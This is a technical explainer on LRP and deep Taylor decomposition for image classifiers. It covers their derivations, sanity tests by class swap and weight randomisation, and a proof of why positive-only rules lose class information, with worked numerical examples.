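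Deep Taylor decomposition also had no settings to adjust. In the same paper, the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well for CaffeNet, but its maps were often too sparse for GoogLeNet and contained a lot of negative relevance for the digits. The deep Taylor maps looked similar in all these cases. However, the older LRP rules gave sharper maps and tended to put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left explaining this to future work.

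These experiments did not establish that the cleaner maps were more accurate. The comparison on photographs was made by eye. Montavon and colleagues took the similarity between the CaffeNet and GoogLeNet maps as a sign that the method works across architectures, but maps that hardly depended on the network would look similar too. The digit networks had only one output, so tests on them could not reveal the loss of class information that later studies found.

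### Deriving the rule for one neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition is based on Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function near a chosen point from its value and slopes there. To explain an output f(x), we choose a root point x̃, where the function is zero, and keep only the first-order terms:

f(x) ≈ Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivatives taken at x̃.

Each term is the relevance of one input. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a network that detects buildings. A good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred, so that only the building's pixels differ and receive relevance.

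Such a root is hard to find for a whole network. The search is slow and can fail, and the nearest root may differ from the image by changes too small to interpret. A ReLU network without biases does have one root that is easy to find, the image scaled down almost to zero. This scaling leaves each neuron on or off as before and shrinks the logit in proportion. But *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) shows that expanding around this root gives gradient times input.

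Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. Take a neuron j whose inputs a_i are zero or positive and whose bias b_j is zero or negative, and suppose that its relevance equals its activation:

R_j = max(0, Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j).

If the neuron is silent, it has no relevance to pass on. If it is active, we can look for a root by moving away from the actual inputs in a direction v:

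ã_i = a_i − t · v_i.

The neuron falls silent when its sum reaches zero, which happens at

t = R_j / Σ_k v_k w_kj.

The slope with respect to input i is w_ij all the way from the root to the actual inputs, so the first-order terms are exact:

R_i←j = w_ij (a_i − ã_i) = (v_i w_ij / Σ_k v_k w_kj) · R_j.

Gu and colleagues considered whether the missing higher-order terms could explain why the maps ignore the class, but they proved that including those terms gives the same rules.

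The direction v now determines the rule. For the positive-only rule, set v_i = a_i where the weight is positive and v_i = 0 where it is negative. Then v_i w_ij equals z_ij⁺, and the formula becomes

R_i←j = (z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺) · R_j.

This root is found by lowering the inputs that excite the neuron until its activation is zero, while leaving the inhibiting inputs unchanged. An input with the same value at the root and in the data gets no relevance, so negative contributions disappear from the map.

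Other directions produce the other rules. The table applies these rules to the top neuron for class A in the three-neuron example, which has weights 2, 1 and −2 and inputs all equal to 1.

| Rule | How the inputs move towards the root | Root point | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | All shrink in proportion | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, −2) |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | All shrink, exciting ones twice as fast | (0.5, 0.5, 0.75) | (1, 0.5, −0.5) |
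| Positive-only | Only exciting ones shrink | (0.67, 0.67, 1) | (0.67, 0.33, 0) |
| Bounded-input, range 0 to 2 | Exciting ones towards 0, inhibiting ones towards 2 | (0.8, 0.8, 1.2) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) |
| w² | By the shortest route | (0.78, 0.89, 1.22) | (0.44, 0.11, 0.44) |

The neuron's output is zero at all five roots, so choosing between them requires a further argument. Montavon and colleagues require the root to be a possible input, which after a ReLU means it contains no negative values. This still allows LRP-0. They also require that no score in the map is negative, which rules LRP-0 out. But they impose this requirement as a definition, and they acknowledge that it assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence. The derivation therefore doesn't show that negative contributions are unimportant.

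The positive-only rule is not the only rule that can meet these two requirements. In the table, the w² root also contains no negative values, gives no negative scores, and is closer to the actual inputs (a distance of 0.33 instead of 0.47). For other neurons, however, the w² root can include impossible negative activations, and the nearest permissible root can be hard to find. Montavon and colleagues therefore search only along a line segment that is certain to contain a permissible root, and the positive-only rule follows from their choice of segment.

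If no weight is zero, any scores that add up to R_j correspond to a root, ã_i = a_i − R_i←j / w_ij. Raising the inhibiting input until the neuron outputs zero gives the root (1, 1, 1.5). Its scores are (0, 0, 1), so all the relevance goes to the only input that lowered the logit. This map meets both requirements, but it makes little sense as an explanation of what supports class A.

### From one neuron to a deep network

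The derivation assumed that a neuron's relevance equals its activation. Gu and colleagues object that this holds only in the last layer, and they call the theoretical foundation inappropriate. They are right that the two are not equal further down, but the argument for deep networks needs only a weaker assumption. If the layer above uses the positive-only rule, the relevance of neuron j is

R_j = a_j · c_j, where c_j = Σ_k w_jk⁺ R_k / Σ_i a_i w_ik⁺.

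The outer sum runs over the neurons k in the layer above, and the inner sum runs over all the inputs i of neuron k. Montavon and colleagues treat the factor c_j as a positive constant, on the grounds that it depends mainly on the higher layers and only weakly on the layers below. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's output by a positive constant is the same as scaling its weights and bias by that constant. The constant then cancels in the formula for the shares, so the same rule applies again.

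The objection therefore depends on whether c_j is close to constant. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue that no single constant can work for all inputs, because a different input can produce a completely different output and therefore different relevance. They allow that a constant could be a valid approximation within one linear region, a connected part of the input space where the network's gradient stays the same.

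In the three-neuron example, the factor c changes considerably as neuron 1 of the lower layer moves toward the root point, where its activation is zero. With two layers and class A as the target, c for this neuron starts at 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67. If we lower the neuron's activation from 1 to 2/3 and keep the other two at 1, the top neuron's activation falls to 1/3 and c drops to about 0.29. When neuron 1's activation reaches 0.5, the top neuron's activation and c are both zero.

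Montavon and colleagues also avoided this approximation by training a separate model to predict the relevance of neurons from the activations below and the relevance above. On the digit task, its heatmaps were about as good as those from the simpler method. This suggests that the approximation did little visible harm there, although the network had only two layers of ReLU neurons.

### Root points that can justify any map

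Sixt and Landgraf proved more generally that a valid root has to lie in the same linear region as the input, and that expanding the network layer by layer doesn't enlarge this region. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so each may be tiny.

They tested whether the usual rules respect this limit, using an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons and 1,000 random inputs. For every rule they tested, the gradient at some roots differed from the gradient at the input, so those roots were in another region. Some roots didn't change the network's output, so they could not explain it. One counterexample is enough to disprove a general guarantee, but the experiment doesn't measure how common the problem is in trained image classifiers.

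Sixt and Landgraf's main result depends on how the roots respond to a small change in the input. If the roots stay fixed, the layer-by-layer expansion reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between input and root. With a root at zero, this is gradient times input again, which deep Taylor decomposition was meant to replace with something more stable. If the roots move with the input, as they do under the positive-only rule, the formula gains a term that depends on how they move. The theory barely restricts this term, so a suitable choice of roots can produce any map. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, which is the only method that satisfies a particular set of four axioms. Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable uniqueness result.

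People have cited the theory as a reason to trust LRP. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview in which Andreas Holzinger and others list the theoretical underpinning among LRP's main advantages and say it makes the method trustworthy and robust. If the theory can justify any map, it provides no evidence for a particular one. But the critique doesn't prove that any particular LRP map is wrong. A rule can describe a network well without a satisfactory derivation, and Bach and colleagues proposed LRP-0 and the alpha-beta rule before deep Taylor decomposition existed.

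### The alpha-beta rule as a two-player game

Deep Taylor decomposition did not cover the alpha-beta rule with β above zero. That rule produces negative relevance, which violates the requirement that scores be positive and makes some of the factors c_j negative. *Playing the Network Backward*, a 2026 paper from Fraunhofer HHI, TU Berlin and other institutions, derives the whole alpha-beta family differently. Excitation Backprop treats the positive-only rule as a random walk from the output back to the input, and the paper extends this idea by adding an opponent.

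The first player starts the game at the target neuron. At each neuron, the current player stops if the neuron is inactive and otherwise tosses a coin. On heads, the same player moves to an input that contributed positively. On tails, the opponent takes over and moves to an input that contributed negatively. The player who moves picks the input at random, with probability proportional to the size of its contribution. A bias counts as an additional input, and the game ends there.

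These probabilities are the players' best strategies. A move is worth the logarithm of the contribution's size, and players also receive a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of their choices. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the best strategy is to choose each input in proportion to its contribution. With a smaller weight, players would choose the inputs with the largest contributions more often. The strategies form an equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

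To obtain the relevance map, we count how often each player reaches each input, multiplying a visit's weight by 2α for every heads along the way and by 2β for every tails. An input's relevance is the first player's weighted count minus the opponent's, multiplied by the logit. For class A in the one-layer example, with α = 2 and β = 1, the first player reaches input 1 with probability 1/3 and input 2 with probability 1/6, and the opponent reaches input 3 with probability 1/2. Multiplying these by 4, 4 and 2 gives scores of 4/3, 2/3 and −1, the same as under the alpha-beta rule. *Playing the Network Backward* proves that both methods give the same scores for ReLU networks of any depth.

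The game gives negative relevance a clear meaning. After the coin lands tails twice, it is the first player's turn again, so an input that inhibits an inhibiting neuron counts in favour of the class. The game also reflects what the network computes, because its equilibrium values are the logarithms of the network's activations.

But α and β only affect how we weight the visits afterwards. The players behave the same way for α = 1 and β = 0 as for α = 2 and β = 1, and the positive-only rule gives zero weight to every walk that includes a tails. The equilibrium therefore gives no reason to prefer one setting over another, or to leave out negative evidence.

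The same paper derives the gradient from the equilibrium of a second game, so having such a derivation doesn't distinguish the alpha-beta rule from the gradient either. *Playing the Network Backward* calls its games "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities", because a network's architecture doesn't determine which game to use. The derivation proves that the alpha-beta rule follows from a particular set of payoffs and weights, and changing these suggests new rules. It doesn't prove that the map reflects what the network relied on. In the paper's experiments, some alpha-beta maps kept part of their structure after the network's weights had been randomised.

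## Testing whether a map depends on the class and on the model

Deep Taylor decomposition and the backward game do not establish whether a map reflects what the network relied on, so researchers also test the finished maps. The simplest tests keep the network fixed and change the target class. Others replace the logit with random numbers and send those back through the layers, or replace the network's weights with random ones. All of these tests measure how similar two maps are, and several misleading results come from how that similarity is measured.

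### Swapping the target class

A class-swap test runs an image through the network once, then computes one map for the predicted class and another for a different class. Gu and colleagues did this with AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, three classifiers trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. For each image, they made one map for each of the network's top three classes and a fourth for ten classes together, drawn at random from the hundred highest-scoring ones. Under the positive-only rule, the four maps were almost identical within each network. The maps differed visibly between networks, as AlexNet's were blurry and VGG-16's were sharper than GoogLeNet's.

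The fourth map helps to rule out shared evidence, because its ten random classes have less in common than an image's top three. The top three are often closely related, such as three breeds of dog, and a faithful method could give them similar maps. However, LRP is linear in its starting relevance, so the map for ten classes is a weighted sum of ten separate maps, and the features that distinguish any one class tend to average out. A single unrelated class would be a stricter comparison. Gu and colleagues also presented this result as pictures, which leaves the size of the remaining differences unclear.

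Sixt and colleagues used the positive-only rule on VGG-16 to compute maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from one photograph. They scaled both maps to the range from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. The L1 norm of the result, which adds up the absolute differences, was 0.000371. Even if this number is an average per pixel and not a sum, the maps differ on average by less than 0.04% of their range, which is too little for a viewer to see.

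### Random logits and structural similarity

One photograph could be an exception, so Sixt and colleagues also tested 200 ImageNet images. For each image, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a random one usually has little to do with the picture.

They measured the similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. For a patch A in one map and the patch B at the same place in the other, it is

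SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average values in the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and σ_AB is their covariance, which is positive when the two patches tend to be bright in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fractions stable when a patch is nearly blank. The first fraction compares overall brightness and the second compares the pattern. Averaging over all patches gives 1 for identical maps and a value near 0 for unrelated patterns.

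For the methods that failed, including the positive-only rule, SSIM was very close to 1, so the map for a random class was almost the same as the map for the correct one. The other methods had an SSIM between 0.4 and 0.8. Sixt and colleagues found the same two groups on ResNet-50, a deeper network with skip connections.

Values of 0.4 to 0.8 still indicate a good deal of similarity, but some of it may arise because SSIM counts two blank patches as a perfect match. If two maps highlight non-overlapping 5% portions of an image and are blank elsewhere, roughly 90% of their patches match. A high SSIM is therefore weak evidence that sparse maps highlight the same regions. The gap between the two groups is more informative than any single value, because all methods explained the same images.

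### Overlap among the highest-scoring pixels

A newer test avoids the problem with blank areas by comparing only the highest-scoring pixels. Williamson and colleagues compute maps for the network's top two classes, take the top 5% of pixels in each, and count how many appear in both sets. A method passes if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume the data follow a bell curve, rejects a median overlap of 50% or more.

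They applied the measure to their own method, CASE, and to Grad-CAM and similar methods, which produce coarse maps by weighting the channels of a late convolutional layer. They did not test LRP. On ImageNet, CASE passed with all four networks (DenseNet-201, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt), while Grad-CAM passed only with DenseNet-201.

The result for DenseNet depended on which layer the maps came from. At the last convolutional layer, fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class, and all six methods passed. At the final normalisation layer, nearly all channels were active, and only CASE and Score-CAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, still passed. A class-swap result therefore applies to a method in a particular network and configuration, and the same is true of results for LRP rules.

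The 50% threshold is lenient. Two unrelated sets that each contain 5% of the pixels overlap by only about 5% on average, so a method could pass with nine times as much overlap as chance. Random noise would pass. Score-CAM also passed on ResNet-50, although in Williamson and colleagues' own pictures for a ResNet, its maps for two classes often look identical or are missing. Score-CAM may have passed because of the missing maps, since the top 5% of pixels in a blank map is arbitrary.

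Negative logits can make this test misleading, as they can with correlation. In the invented scores for method B in the first section, the highest score is in the zebra region for "zebra" and in the grass for "sofa", so the overlap would be zero. Choosing the top two classes usually prevents this, since both tend to have positive logits, but it also makes the two classes more likely to share evidence.

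Satellite images suit class swaps because one scene can contain farmland, buildings and water, all correct labels. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined ten ways of scoring explanations on three datasets of such images, including the random-logit test and a test that randomises the network's weights. They found these two more stable than scores based on covering parts of the image or on how well a map matches an object's location. Stability here means only that a score responds consistently when the experimenters disturb the inputs or the explanation, so a stable score can still measure the wrong property.

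### Sending random vectors back through the layers

Class swaps use only the classes that a network happens to have. Cosine similarity convergence, a measure that Sixt and colleagues introduced, replaces them with random numbers. After an ordinary forward pass, the program fills one layer with random relevance, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and propagates it downwards with the rule under test. It does this again with a second set of random numbers. At each lower layer, it then computes the cosine similarity of the two results a and b:

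cos(a, b) = Σ_i a_i b_i / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Two long random vectors start out close to 0. If the cosine approaches 1 on the way down, the lower layers receive the same pattern no matter what the upper layer sent. (A cosine of −1 means the same pattern with the sign reversed.)

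The table illustrates this with the three-neuron example. Instead of random vectors, it uses the starting relevances for classes A and B, which are at right angles to each other.

| Layers passed | Cosine under LRP-0 | Cosine under the positive-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.44 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0.96 |

Under the positive-only rule, the maps for A and B become more alike with every layer. After four layers, the map for A is about (0.30, 0.41, 0.30) and the map for B is (0.30, 0.30, 0.41).

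Sixt and colleagues propagated five random vectors back through the network for each of 200 images. Every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a median cosine similarity of at least 0.99 on some network. DeepLIFT, which is related to LRP, explains how the output differs from the output for a reference image, and it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. The positive-only rule was among the fastest to converge. Its median cosine similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network trained on the small images of CIFAR-10.

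The alpha-beta rule also converged with the common setting α = 2 and β = 1, so allowing some negative relevance did not prevent the problem. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged considerably on ResNet-50 but less strongly on VGG-16, where the maps were also noisier. The next section explains why the balance between positive and negative shares has this effect.

Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 differ by 14% of their length. At 0.999999, they differ by 0.14%. Such small differences can still contain information about the class. The part the maps share dominates each map on its own, but subtracting one map from another makes the differences visible.

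In convolutional layers, the measure can also miss differences in where the relevance falls. These layers have a set of channels at each position in a grid. Sixt and colleagues compute the cosine separately at each position and report the median. A value near 1 means that each position has a fixed pattern across its channels, but the amount of relevance there can still vary. One map could put most of its relevance on the left half of a photograph and another on the right half, with a cosine of 1 everywhere. For the positive-only rule, the random-logit test checks for such differences because it compares whole maps. The cosine jumps at the input because each pixel has only three colour channels.

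### Randomising the network's weights

Another test keeps the class fixed and changes the network. Julius Adebayo and others proposed it in 2018 as a sanity check. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the last layer back to the first, and recomputed the map after each step. Each step destroys more of what the network has learned. If the map hardly changes, it cannot explain how the learned weights produced the prediction.

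Sixt and colleagues credit the 2018 study with showing that Guided Backpropagation fails this test. They repeated the test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with more methods. DeepLIFT passed, but deep Taylor decomposition, the positive-only rule and several related methods failed, with SSIM staying close to 1 even after some of the convolutional layers were randomised. Sixt and colleagues also confirmed that a programming error in the 2018 study had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised, so some of its published maps were wrong.

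Random weights in the last layer can make the target logit negative, which flips the sign of a positive-only map. The flipped map would have a low SSIM with the original, although it still highlights the same places. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared each new map with both the original and its inverse and kept the higher score.

Randomising only the last layer is almost the same as a class swap. The activations in all the layers below stay the same, and the target neuron gets new incoming weights, as if it stood for an invented class. A rule that gives nearly the same map for any relevance arriving from the top will therefore fail both tests. When the randomisation reaches lower layers, the activations change too, and it is harder to say how different the maps should be.

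### Noise and surviving activations

The strongest criticism of the randomisation test comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Most of them also worked on the original LRP paper. They noticed that the test disagreed sharply with occlusion tests, which cover the parts of an image that a map marks as important and measure how much the prediction worsens.

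In their occlusion test, Binder and colleagues took the 30 image regions with the highest average scores in the map and replaced them one by one with patches from a blurred copy of the image. If the map is good, the model's score for the predicted class should fall quickly. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one. These last three methods had looked better under weight randomisation.

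Binder and colleagues trace part of this disagreement to SSIM. They proved that, among maps whose patches have fixed averages and don't tend to vary in opposite directions, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the patches are uncorrelated. Random noise meets this condition. With a covariance of zero, the second fraction of SSIM becomes

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

For maps scaled from 0 to 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009. If the scores in both patches have a standard deviation of 0.2, the fraction is about 0.011, so two noise maps get a nearly perfect result in a test that rewards low similarity. Work on shattered gradients showed that gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which lowers their SSIM whether or not they reflect the learned weights. The same objection applies to the random-logit test when it uses SSIM. A method that scores 0.4 may depend more on the class than one that scores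 0.8, or it may just be noisier.

Their other explanation is that the network's lower layers still turn the image into features when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, nothing above them can depend on it, so a faithful map must give that pixel almost no relevance both before and after the randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised the part of VGG-16 above layer 12 with five different sets of random weights. The LRP maps still marked facial features, the outline of a fish and a golf ball, and still left out a lake surface and grass. A map that explained only the activations at layer 12, without the layers above, had a similar pattern.

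Randomizing the weights changes the output, but the regions with the strongest activations usually still dominate it. Binder and colleagues consider two groups of inputs to a neuron, where every activation in the strong group is at least K times as large as any in the weak group. They draw the neuron's weights at random around zero and bound the probability that the strong group contributes a positive amount and the weak group contributes at least as much. For groups of equal size and K = 10, this probability is at most about 3%.

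Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single convolutional layer near the output of ResNet-34, most of the signal bypassed it, so the logits of the thousand classes remained strongly correlated with their old values. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the network's output had barely changed either. When they split the map into two parts, the part from the skip connection was almost the same as before, while the part from the randomised weights was very different.

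The result can also depend on the details of the comparison. Binder and colleagues cite a note by Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly in which Integrated Gradients fails the test if the maps show absolute values but passes if they keep their signs. They also cite work that found that the same method can do well or badly depending on the model and the task.

These are convincing objections to using SSIM to rank methods. Binder and colleagues still accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, and they recommend the similarity score only as a pass-or-fail check. They also acknowledge that occlusion is imperfect, because a partly blurred image is unlike the network's training images and the result depends on how one alters the image.

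But these objections do not justify the positive-only rule. Swapping the class leaves the network and all its activations unchanged, so surviving activations can explain why the lake stays blank in every map, but not why a zebra and an elephant should receive the same shares for both classes. The VGG-16 experiment also produced its LRP maps with a composite of LRP-gamma in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected ones, rather than the positive-only rule throughout. And an occlusion test that follows only the predicted class cannot detect class-insensitivity. If the photograph contains one object, covering it lowers the score, so a map that outlines the object for every class does well on the test.

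### Limits on the size of the scores

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, offer another reason why LRP reacts weakly to randomised weights. They prove limits on how large the scores can become. If the starting relevance is nonnegative and adds up to 1, the positive scores under the alpha-beta rule after t layers add up to at most

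2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t.

For the positive-only rule, the limit is 1 at every depth. In the three-neuron example with β = 1, the positive scores after one layer are 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to the limit of 2. The formula for the limit does not include the weights. The corresponding limit for the gradient is a product of the sizes of the weight matrices, so it grows when the weights do.

According to the 2025 analysis, LRP has low sensitivity to randomisation because the alpha-beta rule works with shares. Doubling all the weights into a neuron doubles both its positive contributions and their sum, so the shares stay the same. This makes the scores robust to large weights.

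That explanation is incomplete. A limit on the total of the scores doesn't determine which pixels get them, and randomisation tests usually rescale the maps before comparing them. Experiments in the same paper measured the distance between two averages, each taken over the maps for 25 noisy copies of an image. On ResNet-50, this distance was 447 times as large for the squared gradient as for the positive-only rule, but only 2.2 times as large once both averages had been scaled to the same length. Most of the positive-only rule's advantage therefore came from the size of the scores, which a heatmap doesn't show. The bounds help predict how many noisy copies one needs to average, but they don't explain why the pattern in a map survives when the weights change.

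### Comparing paths instead of maps

*Playing the Network Backward* moves the comparison from the map to the paths that relevance takes through the network. In the backward game, each path from the output down to an input or a stopping point has a probability. If P(ζ) and Q(ζ) are the probabilities of path ζ in two networks, the Hellinger distance between them is

H = √(1 − Σ_ζ √(P(ζ) Q(ζ))).

It is 0 if all the probabilities agree and 1 if the networks have no path in common. The sum runs over an enormous number of paths, but one backward pass computes it exactly because each step depends only on the current neuron.

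When the experimenters randomised a network layer by layer, starting at the output, the distance rose as soon as they changed the first layer and levelled off near the value for two completely random networks. That value was below 1 because random networks share some short paths, which end early at inactive neurons. Among paths that reached the input, the distance was close to 1.

The maps changed much less. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, maps from the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals after full randomisation, the highest of any method tested. LRP-epsilon kept a correlation of 0.34 on VGG-16, so maps from outside the alpha-beta family can also partly resemble the originals. For individual images, the distance and the similarity of the maps were almost unrelated, with a correlation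 of at most 0.19.

The path distance therefore separates trained from randomised networks even where their maps look alike. It shows that the information is present in the backward calculation but disappears when we add up all the paths that end at the same pixel. However, modest changes in each layer are enough to bring a distance over whole paths close to its maximum. Suppose the routing at every neuron overlaps by 0.8 in the two networks, measured by the same sum as in the formula. After ten layers, the overlap between whole paths is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and H is about 0.94. A large distance also does not help someone who sees only the heatmap, and the paper acknowledges that the failure at the level of maps remains.

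### Why the failure was easy to miss

Single-object test images and the lack of ground truth are two reasons why so few people noticed the problem. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, describes how the lack of ground truth misleads people who judge maps by eye. A plausible map leads them to the right conclusion only if the network works properly and the explanation is accurate. If the network relies on the background but the method outlines the object, the map looks convincing and hides the fault.

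Methods like the positive-only rule also tend to trace the contours of objects, which people find easy to recognise. Sixt and colleagues contrast this with an earlier finding by Robert Geirhos and others that image networks rely more on texture. In that earlier work, a network classified the shape of a cat filled with elephant skin as an elephant. A map that sharply outlined the cat would look like a good explanation, but would show little about why the network classified the image as an elephant.

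Some numerical evaluations also failed to detect the problem. One removes the pixels that a method marks as important, retrains the network on the altered images and measures how much its accuracy drops. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation performed equally badly on this test, and both did worse than a random choice of pixels. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the test doesn't distinguish methods that lose information from the upper layers from methods that keep it.

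Scaling each map separately for display also hides differences in the size of the scores. Klotz and colleagues show LRP maps of a satellite scene with farmland and buildings. The scores range from 0 to 0.02 for farmland and from 0 to 1 for buildings. The two maps would look equally strong on separate scales, but the farmland map would be almost invisible on a shared one. However, a shared scale can also make the same pattern look different in two maps. Showing the maps on separate scales with the logits printed beside them avoids both problems.

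A map that ignores the class may do little harm in some applications. Sixt and colleagues give the example of a 2019 study in which Moritz Böhle and others used the positive-only rule to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Sixt and colleagues argue that small local features are enough in this case because they predict the disease, and that the scans lack conflicting evidence because the disease affects the whole brain. A map of the features the network responded to could then be close to a map of the evidence for the disease.

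This argument rests on the task, not on a test of those maps. It would fail if some regions of a scan supported the diagnosis while others counted against it, or if a doctor wanted to know why the network chose Alzheimer's disease over another form of dementia. Swapping the class on the same scans would test whether the maps could help answer such a question.

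## Why positive-only rules lose the class

Under the positive-only rule, every layer mixes the relevance it receives, so after enough layers the map hardly depends on the class from which the relevance started. Sixt and colleagues proved this with a theorem about products of matrices. Other researchers have attributed the problem to the ReLUs and pooling layers, or have argued that the maps approximately reproduce the input image.

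### Products of non-negative matrices

With fixed rules, LRP multiplies the starting relevance by one matrix per layer. Each column of a matrix lists the shares in which one neuron's relevance is divided among its inputs. In their 2025 work on the size of LRP scores, Binder and colleagues use the fact that each column sums to 1 under any rule that conserves relevance. Under the positive-only rule, the shares are also never negative, so we can read them as probabilities.

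*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) defines relevance with a random walk. The walk starts at the output neuron of the chosen class. At each neuron, it moves down to one of the inputs that excited that neuron, with probability equal to the input's share of the excitation. A neuron's relevance is the probability that the walk visits it. Walks that start at different classes can reach the same neuron, and from there they have the same chance of reaching any given pixel.

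Let C be the product Z_1 Z_2 ⋯ Z_n, where Z_1 belongs to the layer nearest the input. If all the columns of C are multiples of a single vector c, then C is a rank-1 matrix, and for any starting relevance v

C = c γᵀ and C v = (γ · v) c.

The vector γ has one entry per class, and γ · v is a single number, so the starting relevance can change only the scale or sign of the map. If the entries of c sum to 1, conservation makes every entry of γ equal to 1. The method is then class-insensitive, and c is the map that all classes share.

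Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product A_1 A_2 A_3 ⋯ of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix under the following conditions:

- The sizes of the matrices stay below some bound.
- The matrices approach a limit.
- No matrix in the sequence has a column of zeros, and neither does the limit.
- No two columns of the limit are at right angles.

Hajnal and Friedland had already proved similar results for square matrices. The last condition means that every two neurons share at least one exciting input, because two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no input has a positive share in both. The identity matrix violates this condition because each neuron passes all its relevance to a different input, so the relevance still depends on the class at any depth.

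The proof can be pictured geometrically. The columns of A_1 are vectors with no negative coordinates, and together they span a cone. Each column of A_1 A_2 is a mixture of these vectors with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone, whereas a negative weight could push it outside. Multiplying by each further matrix mixes the resulting columns again, and the cone narrows until only one direction is left.

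To make this precise, Sixt and colleagues track s_n, the cosine of the widest angle between two columns after n matrices. Scale these columns to length 1 and call them v_i. If the next matrix mixes them with weights a_i and b_i, the two new columns have the cosine

Σ_ij a_i b_j (v_i · v_j) / (‖Σ_i a_i v_i‖ · ‖Σ_i b_i v_i‖) ≥ s_n.

The inequality holds because every product v_i · v_j is at least s_n, while the two lengths in the denominator are at most Σ_i a_i and Σ_i b_i. The widest angle therefore never grows. If s_n converged to a value below 1, it would still have to increase by some minimum factor infinitely often, which is impossible because a cosine cannot exceed 1. This argument fails only for the excluded matrices.

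A real network has a finite number of layers, all with different matrices, so we can't use the theorem to work out how close a particular network comes to a rank-1 matrix. The picture of the two walkers gives a usable estimate, based on how much the columns overlap. The overlap of two columns is the sum, over all inputs, of the smaller of their two shares. If every pair of columns in a layer has an overlap of at least s, the layer multiplies the total absolute difference between two relevance vectors with the same sum by at most 1 − s. With an overlap of 0.5 in each of ten layers, less than 0.1% of the original difference would remain.

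Sixt and colleagues also simulated how fast matrix products converge, using random matrices the size of VGG-16's layers. When the matrices were non-negative, the columns of their product approached a single direction exponentially fast. After seven multiplications, the columns' directions were indistinguishable at the computer's numerical precision. Setting half the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly. However, the simulation treated each convolution as if it acted on one position at a time, so it measured how channels mix but not how positions mix.

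### Collapse with depth in the three-neuron example

Under the positive-only rule, the matrix for one layer of the three-neuron example has the columns (2/3, 1/3, 0), (0, 2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 0, 2/3). No entry is negative, and any two columns overlap by 1/3, so the theorem applies. The rule produces the following maps.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (24, 33, 24)/81 | (24, 24, 33)/81 | 0.964 |
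| 8 | (2160, 2160, 2241)/6561 | (2241, 2160, 2160)/6561 | 0.9995 |
| 16 | (0.33328, 0.33343, 0.33328) | (0.33328, 0.33328, 0.33343) | 0.9999999 |

Each map consists of a common part, which is 1/3 at every input, and a part that depends on the class. The common part stays the same from layer to layer. The difference between the maps for A and B has a length of 1.41 at the output, and each layer multiplies this length by 1/√3, or about 0.577. It falls to 0.157 after four layers and 0.017 after eight.

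LRP-0 also leaves the common part unchanged, but each layer multiplies the difference by √13, or about 3.6, so after four layers the difference has length 239. The LRP-0 maps therefore consist almost entirely of the part that depends on the class, with large positive and negative scores, whereas the positive-only maps are nearly the same for every class.

The small difference that remains under the positive-only rule is also hard to interpret. Input 2 has the highest score for class A after four layers, input 3 after eight, and input 2 again after sixteen. A user who stretched the colour scale to make the difference visible would see a different input highlighted depending on the depth of the network.

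### Convolutions and skip connections

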